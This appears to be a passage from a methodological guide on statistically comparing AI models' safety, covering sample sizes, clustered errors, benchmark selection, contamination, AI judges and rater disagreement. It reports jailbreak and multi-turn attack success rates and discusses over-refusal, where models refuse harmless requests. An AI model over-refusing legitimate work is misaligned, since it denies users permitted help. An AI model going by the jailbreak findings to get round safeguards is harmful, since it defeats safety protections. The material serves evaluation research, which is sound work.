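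*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) acknowledges that Bayesian methods have advantages in small studies but uses conventional ones. The choice makes little difference if the prior treats all failure rates as equally likely. After 50 prompts with no failures, the Bayesian upper bound is 5.7% and the conventional one is 5.8%. A developer who starts from a prior that the model is probably safe can get a much lower bound, so a safety claim should not rely on such a prior without separate evidence for it.

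### Rare, severe harms

For some harms, such as useful help with a biological weapon, even one failure in 10,000 harmful requests might be too many. An ordinary test is unlikely to find failures that rare. Kaur calculates that a model with a true failure rate of one in 1,000 has a 59% chance of answering 520 prompts without a failure. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 prompts. It takes about 30,000 prompts if the true rate is one in 10,000, and about 300,000 if it is one in 100,000.

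Kaur does not conclude that safety tests are useless. For a harm that occurs in 1% of responses, 299 prompts without a harmful response meet the same standard. The rates in these calculations are assumptions because developers have published few measured rates for the most serious harms.

Comparing two models on a rare harm takes even more test cases. With a ratio margin of 1.5, the sample-size formula gives about 49/p prompts per model when the failure rate p is small. At one failure in 10,000, each model would have to answer about 495,000 independent prompts.

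Testers can use fewer prompts if they make the harm more likely during the test. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) does this by altering a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version. The method samples responses from the unsafe version and weights each one by how likely the original model was to produce it, relative to the unsafe version. This technique, called importance sampling, can estimate very small probabilities from far fewer responses, but it gives no guarantee of how accurate the estimate is.

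*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that computes a guaranteed lower bound on the probability that a model will answer a given prompt harmfully. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. The possible answers therefore form a tree, and the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities along its branch. The algorithm explores part of this tree. When a partial answer is already harmful, it counts every continuation as harmful too and adds that branch's probability to a running total. Exploring more branches can only increase the total, so the total is always a valid lower bound. To find harmful branches quickly, the algorithm prioritises those where the model's internal activity resembles its activity on known harmful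 answers.

In one experiment, researchers asked the small model Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive. With a budget of 1,000 generated tokens, ordinary sampling found no harmful answer, and the Clopper-Pearson interval for the probability of one ran from zero to 5.2%. The tree search proved that this probability was at least about four in ten million.

That result disproves any claim that the model never gives such an answer, but it is of little help in comparing two models. To show that a new model is no worse, a tester needs an upper bound on its rate of harmful answers, which still comes from ordinary sampling. The guarantee also depends on the definition of harm. In this experiment, an answer counted as harmful if it named any of three chemicals, so one answer counted even though it listed nitroglycerin, under another name, as an ingredient of nitroglycerin.

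### Why the nominal count overstates the evidence

All these numbers refer to independent prompts, and real test sets rarely consist of them. A tester may write 25 prompts from one template by changing only the subject, and a model that sees through the template will probably refuse all 25. The design effect measures how much information this costs:

design effect = 1 + (k − 1)ρ

Here k is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template, which is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. The effective sample size is the total number of prompts divided by the design effect. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. The 1,470 prompts from the worked example would then be equivalent to about 430 independent ones, and the tester would need about 5,000 prompts to match 1,470 independent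 ones.

The loss can be much larger. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule, and results on questions from the same rule have a correlation of about 0.9, so its effective sample size is only about 130. An accuracy score of 75% that seemed precise to within 1.2 points was precise only to within 7.5.

The usual remedy is a clustered standard error, which treats each group of related prompts as a unit. For a comparison, let dᵢ be 1 if only the new model failed on prompt i, −1 if only the reference model did, and 0 otherwise. The tester adds up dᵢ − d within each template, calls the sum D, and calculates

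SE = √(sum of D² over all templates)/n

Miller found that clustering tripled the standard error of a model's score on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Software such as *evalci* (2026) automates these calculations.

The correction for related prompts is often smaller for a comparison than for a single score, because a template that is hard for both models cancels out of the difference. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), four models answered the same 120 prompts five times each. The 2,400 responses were worth only 407 independent ones for comparing different kinds of prompt, but sharing prompts made comparisons between models more precise. *CuRSE-Bench* (2026), a safety test for image generators, built 10,709 prompts from 1,452 underlying harms. Averaging within groups of related prompts changed its main result only from 0.82 to 0.80, which was still highly significant.

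Clustered standard errors are unreliable when there are few clusters. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, only a hierarchical model gave accurate intervals at every sample size. This kind of model gives each template its own violation rate, treats those rates as draws from a common distribution, and estimates the spread of that distribution from the data. If the templates differ widely, it gives a wider interval for the overall rate.

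Repeated responses to one prompt also provide less evidence than responses to new prompts, because they average out the randomness in a model's answers but not the luck of which prompts the tester chose. In an example by Miller with 198 questions, taking ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5, and taking more could not reduce it below about 6.6.

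Some repetition is still worthwhile. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) sampled 20 responses per prompt from Llama 3.1 8B and found that a single response would have given a different classification from the majority of the 20 for 7.5% of prompts. *SafeStart* (2026), a study of a method for running models more efficiently, repeated its test of each original model four times. On 472 harmful requests, the attack success rate varied by up to 2.75 points between runs of the same model, which is more than a 2-point margin.

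Testers who repeat prompts must also state what they are counting. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Users would want to know the rate per response, because they receive individual responses. Kaur adds that an expert who sends a hundred messages, adapting each to the last reply, has run one trial rather than a hundred.

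Adding prompts also cannot remove an error that affects all of them, such as a judge's bias. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that disagreement between AI judges adds a fixed amount of uncertainty however many items a test has. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) estimates that, in applications that included safety, ignoring the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions made standard errors 53% to 70% too small.

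### Many harms tested at once

A test set of several thousand prompts can contain only a few dozen for each type of harm. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) used 300 HarmBench requests in six categories of 22 to 67 each. Two versions of Mistral-Large each complied with two of the 56 chemical and biological requests, and the test for a difference gave a p-value of 1.000. Yet the 90% interval for the difference runs from about 6 percentage points worse to 6 better, and even this range is approximate because there are so few cases.

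Testing more categories also makes at least one false pass more likely. Suppose a new model is worse than the reference by exactly the margin in each of 16 independent categories. It has a 5% chance of passing in any one category, but a 56% chance of passing in at least one. A developer who announced only the passes would probably make at least one false claim.

The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Holm's method is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. *SafeStart* named its 21 main tests in advance and applied Holm's method to them. Corrections require larger samples. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) calculates that a Bonferroni correction for 40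 pairs of models roughly doubles the number of questions each comparison needs.

A claim that the new model is as safe in every category needs no such correction, because failing in any one category is enough to reject it. But if the test in each of 16 independent categories has 80% power, a model that is equally safe in all of them has less than a 3% chance of passing every test. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 3,500 prompts per category, or 56,000 per model, assuming a 5% violation rate and a 2-point margin.

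### Seven models with 250 prompts each

In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) sent the same 250 attack prompts to seven small open-weight models and took one response per prompt from each. They found significant differences between the models in 14 of the 21 pairs, without correcting for multiple comparisons. In a recalculation from their published rates, nine of the 14 differences remain significant after Holm's correction. Six of those nine involve Mistral-7B, which gave harmful responses to 62% of prompts.

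The other seven pairs showed no significant difference. The table gives 90% intervals calculated from the published rates, treating the prompts as independent.

| Pair, higher rate first | Attack success rates | Difference | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3-8B | 18.4% and 17.2% | 1.2 points | −4.4 to 6.8 |
| Phi-4-14B and Llama-3.1-8B | 20.0% and 18.4% | 1.6 points | −4.2 to 7.4 |
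| Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B | 30.8% and 29.2% | 1.6 points | −5.1 to 8.3 |
| Phi-4-14B and Llama-3-8B | 20.0% and 17.2% | 2.8 points | −2.9 to 8.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B | 29.2% and 26.0% | 3.2 points | −3.4 to 9.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma2-9B | 30.8% and 26.0% | 4.8 points | −1.8 to 11.4 |
| Gemma2-9B and Phi-4-14B | 26.0% and 20.0% | 6.0 points | −0.2 to 12.2 |

None of the seven pairs passes an equivalence test with a margin of 5 points. Even a pair with identical scores would have failed, because every interval is more than 10 points wide. At rates near 18%, showing non-inferiority with a margin of 2 points would take about 4,600 prompts per model.

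Some pairs do support a claim in one direction. Phi-4 is at most 0.2 points worse than Gemma2, and Gemma2 is at most 1.8 points worse than Llama-3.2, so both claims would pass a non-inferiority test with a 2-point margin. Someone who read only "no significant difference" would miss this. But Niloy and Rahaman set no margin in advance, and neither claim would pass at 2 points after correcting for picking the best of 14 possible claims. A paired analysis might narrow the intervals, but it needs the results for each prompt, which the published rates don't include.

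### A trial with 153 novices

The same limits apply to experiments with people, where adding a participant costs far more than adding a prompt. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work for eight weeks with either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. The main outcome was completing three tasks that model the core steps of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded, as did five of the 76 without it.

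The difference was not significant, but the ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, much higher than those they observed. At the planned rates, about 75 people per group would have given 90% power. At the rate observed without AI, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

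Other results from the trial suggest that AI helped somewhat. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues also used a hierarchical model to combine results from all five tasks. They estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% probability of some benefit. They chose this analysis after seeing the data, and it assumes that the tasks are similar enough for results on one to inform estimates for the others.

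The trial supports a claim that these models probably did not raise novices' success by more than about 2.6 times. If AI had no effect, a trial would need roughly 360 people per group, nearly five times as many as this one had, to have an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling of the 6.6% success rate.

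## Which tests should both models take, and who should choose them?

More prompts make a comparison more precise, but only for the kinds of request in the test. If two models differ mainly in how they handle questions about chemical weapons, and the test contains no such questions, even 100,000 prompts will misleadingly show the models as equally safe. The choice of tests therefore matters as much as their size, and the developer of the new model often makes that choice.

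### Picking tests after seeing the results

Suppose two equally safe models take ten tests, and chance alone decides which scores higher on each. The new model will come out ahead on at least three of the ten about 95% of the time. A developer who runs all ten and publishes the best three can therefore nearly always show three wins, and every published number will be correct. Selection works even better when the models really do differ, because the developer can learn which harms its own model handles well. (A later section examines DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks.)

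There is a similar choice in how to score a test. In December 2026 Arena, a company that ranks AI models, published a safety ranking of 15 open-weight models working as agents, meaning they could use tools as well as write. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), Arena took 735 dangerous requests from real conversations and gave each one to each model five times. The models complied in about 15% of runs on average, but they complied at least once in five tries with 28.8% of requests. For the most compliant model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, the two figures were 44.2% and 68.3%. Both ways of counting are legitimate, but a developer that compared its own model's per-run rate with a competitor's five-try rate could make its model look about twice as safe even if the two models behaved the same.

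Compliance also varied by subject, from 18.9% of requests about scams to 11.6% of those about cyberattacks, so a test with a larger share of cyberattack requests would have made the whole group of models look safer.

### Training on the test

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test prompts or close copies of them. This can happen by accident, because many benchmarks are public and developers collect text from the web. The model may then learn to refuse particular wordings without learning to recognise the same request in other words.

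For example, a new model might violate the policy on 2% of a benchmark's published prompts but on 10% of fresh prompts about the same subjects. If a reference model that never saw the benchmark violates the policy on 6% of both, the new model looks three times as safe on the published test when it is less safe. Contamination tends to favour the newer model, since an older one may have finished training before the benchmark came out.

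### Tests that every model passes

A test is saturated when nearly every model scores close to the maximum. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) combines five safety benchmarks into a standard suite and reports one average score per model. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined the four benchmarks that deal with harmful requests and found three of them saturated, with average pass rates between 92% and 94%. Only HarmBench, at 67%, still separated the models well.

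Including saturated tests in an average shrinks real differences between models. If two models differ by 20 points on HarmBench and tie on the other four benchmarks, their averages differ by only 4 points. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench*, a summary of the same HELM results, lists HarmBench as saturated, so it may be near its limit too. Stewart and colleagues may have found more variation because they counted a response as a pass only when both AI judges gave it full marks.

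Testers can drop tests that no longer separate models. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, removed the safety test WildGuardTest from one of its rankings for this reason. But dropping easy prompts changes what a score means. Suppose every model refuses the same 80 of 100 prompts, and on the other 20 one model fails five times and another fails ten times. The gap is 5 points on the full test and 25 points on the hard prompts alone. A tester who sets a margin of 2 points therefore also needs to specify the prompts.

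### Averages that hide a weak category

Two models can have the same average score even when one is far more dangerous. In the table below, each model answered 1,000 prompts in each of five categories.

| Category | Violation rate, model A | Violation rate, model B |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 1% | 17% |
| Self-harm | 5% | 2% |
| Fraud | 5% | 2% |
| Hate | 6% | 2% |
| Privacy | 8% | 2% |
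| Average | 5% | 5% |

Model B helps with biological weapons 17 times as often as model A, but the two would still pass an equivalence test with a margin of 1 point, because the 90% interval for the difference between their averages is about 0.7 points either way.

This tie depends on the mix of prompts and how violations are weighted. If half the prompts were about privacy and the rest were spread evenly over the other categories, model B would look safer, at 3.9% against 6.1%. If each violation on biological weapons counted ten times as much as any other, model A would look safer, at 2.4% against 12.7%. Any single score depends on such weights, and equal weights are also a choice. Setting a separate margin for each category avoids this problem and allows tighter margins for the most serious harms.

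Real results vary as much as those in the example. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (2025) reports an average safety score of 95.7% on misinformation but only 24.3% on privacy and impersonation. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* weights each part of its ranking equally. Four models tie at 71 out of 100, although their scores range from 48 to 55 on one part and from 93 to 99 on another.

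Even one benchmark can measure several behaviours. A quarter of HarmBench's prompts ask for copyrighted text, nearly twice as many as ask about chemical and biological harm. Stewart and colleagues tested whether a single tendency to refuse could explain the results of 81 models. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each prompt's difficulty from passes and failures. They hid a fifth of the results and tried to predict them. With one ability per model, the log-loss (a measure of prediction error) was at least 0.32. It fell to 0.26 when each model had separate abilities for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text. Equal HarmBench scores therefore don't show that two models are equally likely to refuse any particular kind of request.

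### One message, in English

Many safety tests send a model one message in English and judge the reply. *Proprietary problems*, Cisco's evaluation of 15 models, found that results from such tests poorly predicted results in longer conversations. The attack success rate rose from 2.7% with single messages to 24.7% over several turns for GPT-5.4, and from 18.1% to 73.4% for Gemini 3 Pro. The gap between the two models grew from 15 percentage points to 49. For some other models the rate fell in longer conversations, by 35 points in the case of Amazon's Nova Lite. Two models that tie on single-message tests could therefore differ greatly in longer conversations, and either could be the safer one.

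Likewise, results from English prompts support only a claim about safety in English. Translating the prompts helps, but it can miss how people write about a subject in another language. MLCommons, an industry association that develops AI benchmarks, had suppliers produce Hindi prompts partly by machine translation. It then commissioned the Indian organisation Tattle to work with social workers, psychologists and journalists to write 2,000 more about hate and sex-related crimes.

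### When a safety score mostly measures capability

A model may do better on a safety test simply because it is more capable in general. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) named their paper, *Safetywashing*, after the practice of presenting such gains as progress on safety. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The score was the first principal component of the results, the weighted combination of test scores on which the models differed most. They then calculated the correlation between each safety benchmark's ranking of the models and the capability ranking. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

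| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text-based games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

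For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other, so TruthfulQA correlated more strongly with general capability than the capability tests did with one another on average. More capable models were also more sycophantic.

If two models tie on TruthfulQA, the result may show little more than that they are about equally capable. Small changes to a test can affect how closely its scores track capability. BBQ, a test of social bias, has two kinds of question. Scores had a correlation of −0.37 with capability on the ambiguous questions and 0.77 on those with enough context to answer. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting the second kind as a measure of safety, when BBQ's creators intended it only as a check on the first.

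The finding has limits. A gain that comes from capability can still be a gain in safety, because a model that repeats fewer falsehoods misleads fewer people. The models also ranged in size from half a billion parameters to more than a hundred times that. Capability differences dominate in such a varied group, but they may matter less between two leading models of similar ability. Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation with capability doesn't show that a test is good, and they recommend that new safety benchmarks report this correlation.

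Low capability can also make a model look safe. When MLCommons tested prompts that combined text with images, some open-weight models gave harmless answers only because they had misunderstood the request. A more capable successor would score worse if it were just as likely to comply with the harmful requests it understood.

Later evidence suggests that safety benchmarks measure several things, including caution. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected responses from 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and looked for common factors behind the scores. If general capability drove every score, one factor should explain most of the variation. One factor explained only 47%, whereas three, which they call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness, so Ren and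 colleagues' finding about TruthfulQA could be right but not extend to tests of refusal. A benchmark's name was also an unreliable guide to what it measured. Do-Not-Answer consists of harmful requests, but it belonged with TruthfulQA rather than HarmBench.

### Over-refusal as a confounder

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also found that models with high scores on HarmBench tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that look harmful. The correlation between the two scores was around −0.7. Models that refused more harmful requests usually refused more harmless ones too.

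Refusal rates are hard to interpret. If a model gives every request a suspicion score and refuses those above a cut-off, lowering the cut-off will raise refusals of both harmful and harmless requests without making the model any better at telling them apart. The stricter model is safer if the claim is only about misuse. But if the developer attributes the higher refusal rate to better judgement, it also needs to show that refusals of harmless requests have not risen.

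Such a comparison is clearest when the harmful and harmless requests come in matched pairs. FORTRESS, a benchmark from Scale Labs on weapons, political violence and crime, has a harmless version of each harmful prompt. If a new model's refusal rate is 5 percentage points higher on the harmful prompts and 20 points higher on the harmless ones, readers can see that the improvement came with a larger rise in unnecessary refusals.

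### How AILuminate grades a model against a reference

Two public schemes try to make safety scores comparable across developers. The older is AILuminate, which Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, describe in its first full version. It covers 12 categories of hazard:

- Physical: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons.
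- Nonphysical: nonviolent crimes, intellectual property, defamation, hate, and privacy.
- Dependent on context: sexual content, and specialised advice on elections, finance, health or law.

The 24,000 prompts are split at random into a practice set and a confidential official set, each with 12,000 prompts, 1,000 per category. Some prompts imitate naive users who ask directly, and others imitate users who know a simple trick, such as claiming to be a safety researcher, but none imitate expert attackers.

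A system's score is its violation rate on the official set. For every grade except the highest, MLCommons divides this rate by a reference rate. To set the reference rate, it takes the two "accessible" systems (those with fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights) that do best on the benchmark and uses the higher of their violation rates. If those rates are 1.2% and 2%, the reference rate is 2%, which gives the limits in the last column.

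| Grade | Rule | Violation rate if the reference is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | No more than 0.1% of responses violate the standard | 0.1% or less |
| Very Good | At most half the reference rate | Above 0.1%, up to 1% |
| Good | More than 0.5 and less than 1.5 times the reference rate | Above 1%, below 3% |
| Fair | At least 1.5 and less than 3 times the reference rate | From 3%, below 6% |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference rate | 6% or more |

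Each hazard category gets its own grade in the same way, with its own reference rate.

MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* describes "Good" as a competitive level of safety. This grade is close to a claim of non-inferiority with a ratio margin of 1.5, but the reference is a small open-weight system, not the leading product a buyer might have in mind. Two systems with the same grade may also have very different violation rates. In the example, systems with 132 and 348 violations in 12,000 responses would both get "Good", although the second has more than two and a half times as many. Systems with nearly equal rates of 2.9% and 3.1% would get different grades. The judge's errors, which the next section covers, also leave some results uncertain by more than one grade.

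The overall grade gives each category equal weight, so it can hide a serious weakness. A system that failed 12% of the prompts on indiscriminate weapons and no others would have an overall rate of 1%, enough for "Very Good" in the example. Only the grade for weapons would reveal the problem. The reference also changes over time. Ghosh and colleagues expect it to become safer, which would raise the standard but make grades hard to compare from one year to the next.

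### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Artificial Analysis launched its Safety Index on December 1, 2026. The index combines five evaluations (Artificial Analysis, *Toward a safer future*, 2026). Four are adapted from public tests: FORTRESS-AA, CyberSecEval-AA, Iris Safety-AA and OR-Bench-AA. Artificial Analysis developed the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, to check whether refusals hold up against common adversarial techniques.

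The index combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless requests that it answers, and gives more weight to refusals. Whether two models tie therefore depends on the exact weight. Suppose the index were an ordinary weighted average, with two thirds of the weight on refusals. A model that refused 95% of harmful requests and answered 90% of harmless ones would score 93.3, and so would one that refused 99% and answered 82%. With equal weights, they would score 92.5 and 90.5. Readers who care mostly about one kind of error should look at the two rates separately.

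Artificial Analysis deliberately limited the first version of its index to harms that almost everyone condemns, such as child abuse, self-harm, offensive hacking and weapons of mass destruction. It left out bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the right response is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, which depends heavily on context. It plans to add deception, sycophancy and malicious use of tools later. The narrow scope makes the scores less open to dispute, but a tie on the index is not evidence that two models are equally safe on the harms it omits.

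The index tests proprietary models through their developers' own endpoints, the online services that customers' software uses to reach a model. It runs open-weight models locally without any safety filters. Artificial Analysis wants to simulate what a motivated attacker could do, and this difference is realistic for a claim about such an attacker, because someone who downloads a model can leave out the filters. The score is misleading for a company that plans to run an open-weight model behind its own filters, because the score is for a less protected system than the company would use. A gap between a proprietary and an open-weight model on the index could come from the models' training, the filters or both.

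### Fixing the tests in advance

Preregistration means publishing a dated plan before collecting the data. For a safety comparison, the plan should include the model versions, tests, settings, judge and margins, as well as the rules for combining categories and handling faulty prompts. Readers can then tell which results the tester promised to report and which were chosen later. Gringras preregistered the margin for *Safety Under Scaffolding*.

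The main drawback of preregistration is that it reduces flexibility. If testers discover halfway through that some prompts are ambiguous, they still have to report the planned analysis and label the corrected one as a later addition. Preregistration also does little to constrain a developer that already knows the results. A developer that has run the public benchmarks for months before release could register only those its model passes.

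Scale AI took a related precaution when it built one of its test sets. Its red-teamers wrote more than 90% of the prompts from scratch, without aiming at any particular model. A staff member who had not written any of the prompts or seen any model's responses then chose which ones to include.

### Secret prompts and outside testers

Keeping test prompts secret makes it harder to train on them. Artificial Analysis raised the share of private data in its Decision Index from 25% to 45%, partly to prevent gaming. Scale Labs published only 500 of the 1,010 FORTRESS prompts. MLCommons also keeps the details of its AI judge secret, because a developer could otherwise build the judge into a product as a filter and get a perfect score without the product being perfectly safe. It prohibits developers from tuning a system to selectively refuse the benchmark's topics.

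Keeping test prompts secret makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the prompts are realistic or the judgements correct. MLCommons compromises by publishing 10% of its practice set. The prompts also become less secret with use, because testing a proprietary model usually means sending them to its developer's servers. MLCommons therefore holds prompts in reserve to replace old ones. After each replacement, a tester has to run both models again.

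An outside organisation can both choose the tests and keep them secret, as Gray Swan does for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The company's researchers write the benchmarks, keep the prompts private, run them on new models and publish every result. The developer no longer chooses the tests, but outsiders have interests of their own. Gray Swan also works for developers, including Anthropic. Companies that sponsored AILuminate could have their systems included in the first published results, and NVIDIA and Microsoft, which both develop models, helped write the risk taxonomy that accompanies the Safety Index. An outside tester should therefore disclose who pays for the work and who chose which harms to test.

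Cost also limits how much an outsider can test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten prompts, each chosen based on the model's earlier answers, could estimate the model's scores on several full benchmarks and cut the cost by 97% to 99%. That may be enough to spot a large difference between two models, but not to show that their scores are within 2 points of each other. Any flaws in a benchmark also carry over to an estimate of its score.

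### Full reporting and identical settings

Full reporting means listing every test the developer ran on either model, including those that went badly. In the example with ten tests and two equally safe models, readers would see about five wins and five losses instead of three wins. Full reporting makes the report longer and may show attackers where a model is weak. Developers can reduce that risk by publishing rates for each category but not the prompts that succeeded. A long list also lets readers pick favourable results themselves, so the developer should still say in advance which tests will decide the claim.

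Both models also need to take the same test under the same settings, and tests with the same name can differ. HELM's version of HarmBench sends each harmful request directly, while the original applies 16 attack methods to the requests, and the two versions use different judges. HarmBench scores from two developers' system cards may therefore not be comparable. A model's own settings can matter even more. Cisco found that turning on reasoning, which lets a model work through a problem before it answers, lowered the success rate of multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast by 45 points.

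Some testers do manage to match conditions across developers. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how the research organisation FAR.AI tested the safeguards of four leading models under identical conditions. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, but attackers could break those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each.

Identical settings can still be unfair, or unlike real use. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues limited every answer to 1,024 tokens, which treats all models alike but could cut off one that tends to write long answers. AILuminate requires the default settings or those the developer recommends, so settings may differ between systems. Matched settings are better for testing whether the models themselves differ, while default settings better reflect what users will encounter. If the two are likely to give different results, a tester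 should run both.

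## Who decides whether a response is harmful?

Even when two models answer the same prompts under the same settings, the result depends on who labels the responses. Human raters judge each response against a written policy, usually with three to five raters per response and a majority vote. An AI judge is a language model that is given the policy and labels each response, for example as "safe" or "unsafe". AI judges cost far less than human raters, so most large safety tests use them. AILuminate uses an ensemble of fine-tuned models, and people check a small share of the labels (Ghosh et al.). Meta's comparison of Llama 2 with its rivals, which a later section examines, used human ratings.

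### How labelling errors distort a comparison

A judge's sensitivity is the share of harmful responses that it labels harmful. Its specificity is the share of harmless responses that it labels harmless. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out how they determine the violation rate that a tester observes:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

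The part before the plus sign is the violations that the judge catches, and the part after it is false alarms.

If a judge has 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity, two models with true violation rates of 2% and 6% will have observed rates of about 4.7% and 8.2%, so a threefold difference will appear to be less than twofold. These error rates are realistic. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured 87.1% sensitivity and 96.8% specificity for GPT-5.4 on a simpler task, deciding whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made similar points.

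False alarms matter most when violations are rare. If a model's true rate is 0.46% and the judge has 99% specificity, the observed rate is about 1.4%, and about seven in ten flagged responses are harmless.

A judge with the same error rates on both models shrinks the measured gap between them, while one whose error rates differ between the models can create a gap or reverse one. For example, if a judge's sensitivity is 90% for both models, but its specificity is 99% on model A's style of writing and 95% on model B's, it will wrongly flag 1% of A's harmless responses and 5% of B's.

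| | True rate | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 2.8% |
| Model B | 2% | 6.7% |
| Model A, if it were less safe | 6% | 6.3% |

Two equally safe models appear almost 4 points apart. If model A's true violation rate were 6%, three times model B's, A would still look slightly safer.

### How much human raters disagree

People are the usual standard for checking AI judges, but they often disagree about safety. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected an unusually large number of ratings of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. For one set of 990 conversations, they recruited 173 raters in the United States and India and collected 60 to 70 ratings per conversation. For another set, they had 123 American raters label all 350 conversations. They then removed 19 of the 123 for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously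 fast, which left 104.

In the smaller set, just over 60% of ratings were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure". Safety experts labelled the same 350 conversations and disagreed with the crowd's majority vote on 34% of them. The experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd chose "safe" for 30% of all the conversations, and the reverse happened for 4%. Switching from the crowd to the experts would raise the measured violation rate by 26 percentage points without any change in the chatbot. Aroyo and colleagues chose adversarial conversations, so people would probably disagree less about ordinary ones.

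Ratings also varied with the rater's background. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) found that South Asian women were more likely than White raters to call a conversation unsafe, and East Asian women less likely. Ethnicity mattered only in combination with other factors, such as gender or the severity of the harm. A tester who balances a pool of raters by ethnicity and by gender separately could still have too few South Asian women.

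A majority vote discards most of the information about how raters disagree. If 5% of raters object to every response from one model and 45% object to every response from another, both models have a violation rate of zero by majority vote. With small panels, the result also depends on chance. When 40% of the population would object to a response, a majority of three randomly chosen raters will label it harmful 35% of the time. A tester can avoid both problems by reporting the average share of raters who objected, overall and for each group, and setting the margin on that share.

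Testers usually report how often raters agree, but simple percentages can mislead when violations are rare. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters each label 5% of responses harmful and agree on 94% of all responses. They would agree on 90.5% by chance, so kappa is only 0.37, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Each rater flags five responses in every hundred, but only two of those are the same.

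Which group of raters agrees most can depend on how agreement is measured. In the DICES data, Latine raters agreed with each other most on a standard reliability measure, but White raters agreed most when Aroyo and colleagues measured the share of raters who chose the most popular answer.

### Which raters suit which claim

A claim that a model gives no useful help with weapons, or no dangerous medical advice, needs experts in the subject to judge the responses. Other people can see whether the model complied but often can't tell whether its instructions would work. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of AI judges, scored compliance, so malicious code that would not run still counted as harmful. That standard suits a claim about refusals, but for a claim about useful help it would rate a model that writes working code and one that writes broken code as equally dangerous.

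Testing a claim about abuse requires raters from the groups that the abuse targets. Aroyo and colleagues cite earlier research in which African American and LGBTQ raters judged toxicity differently from raters who belonged to neither group. If such a group makes up 10% of a general pool, the other raters can outvote all of its members, so the tester should report the group's ratings separately.

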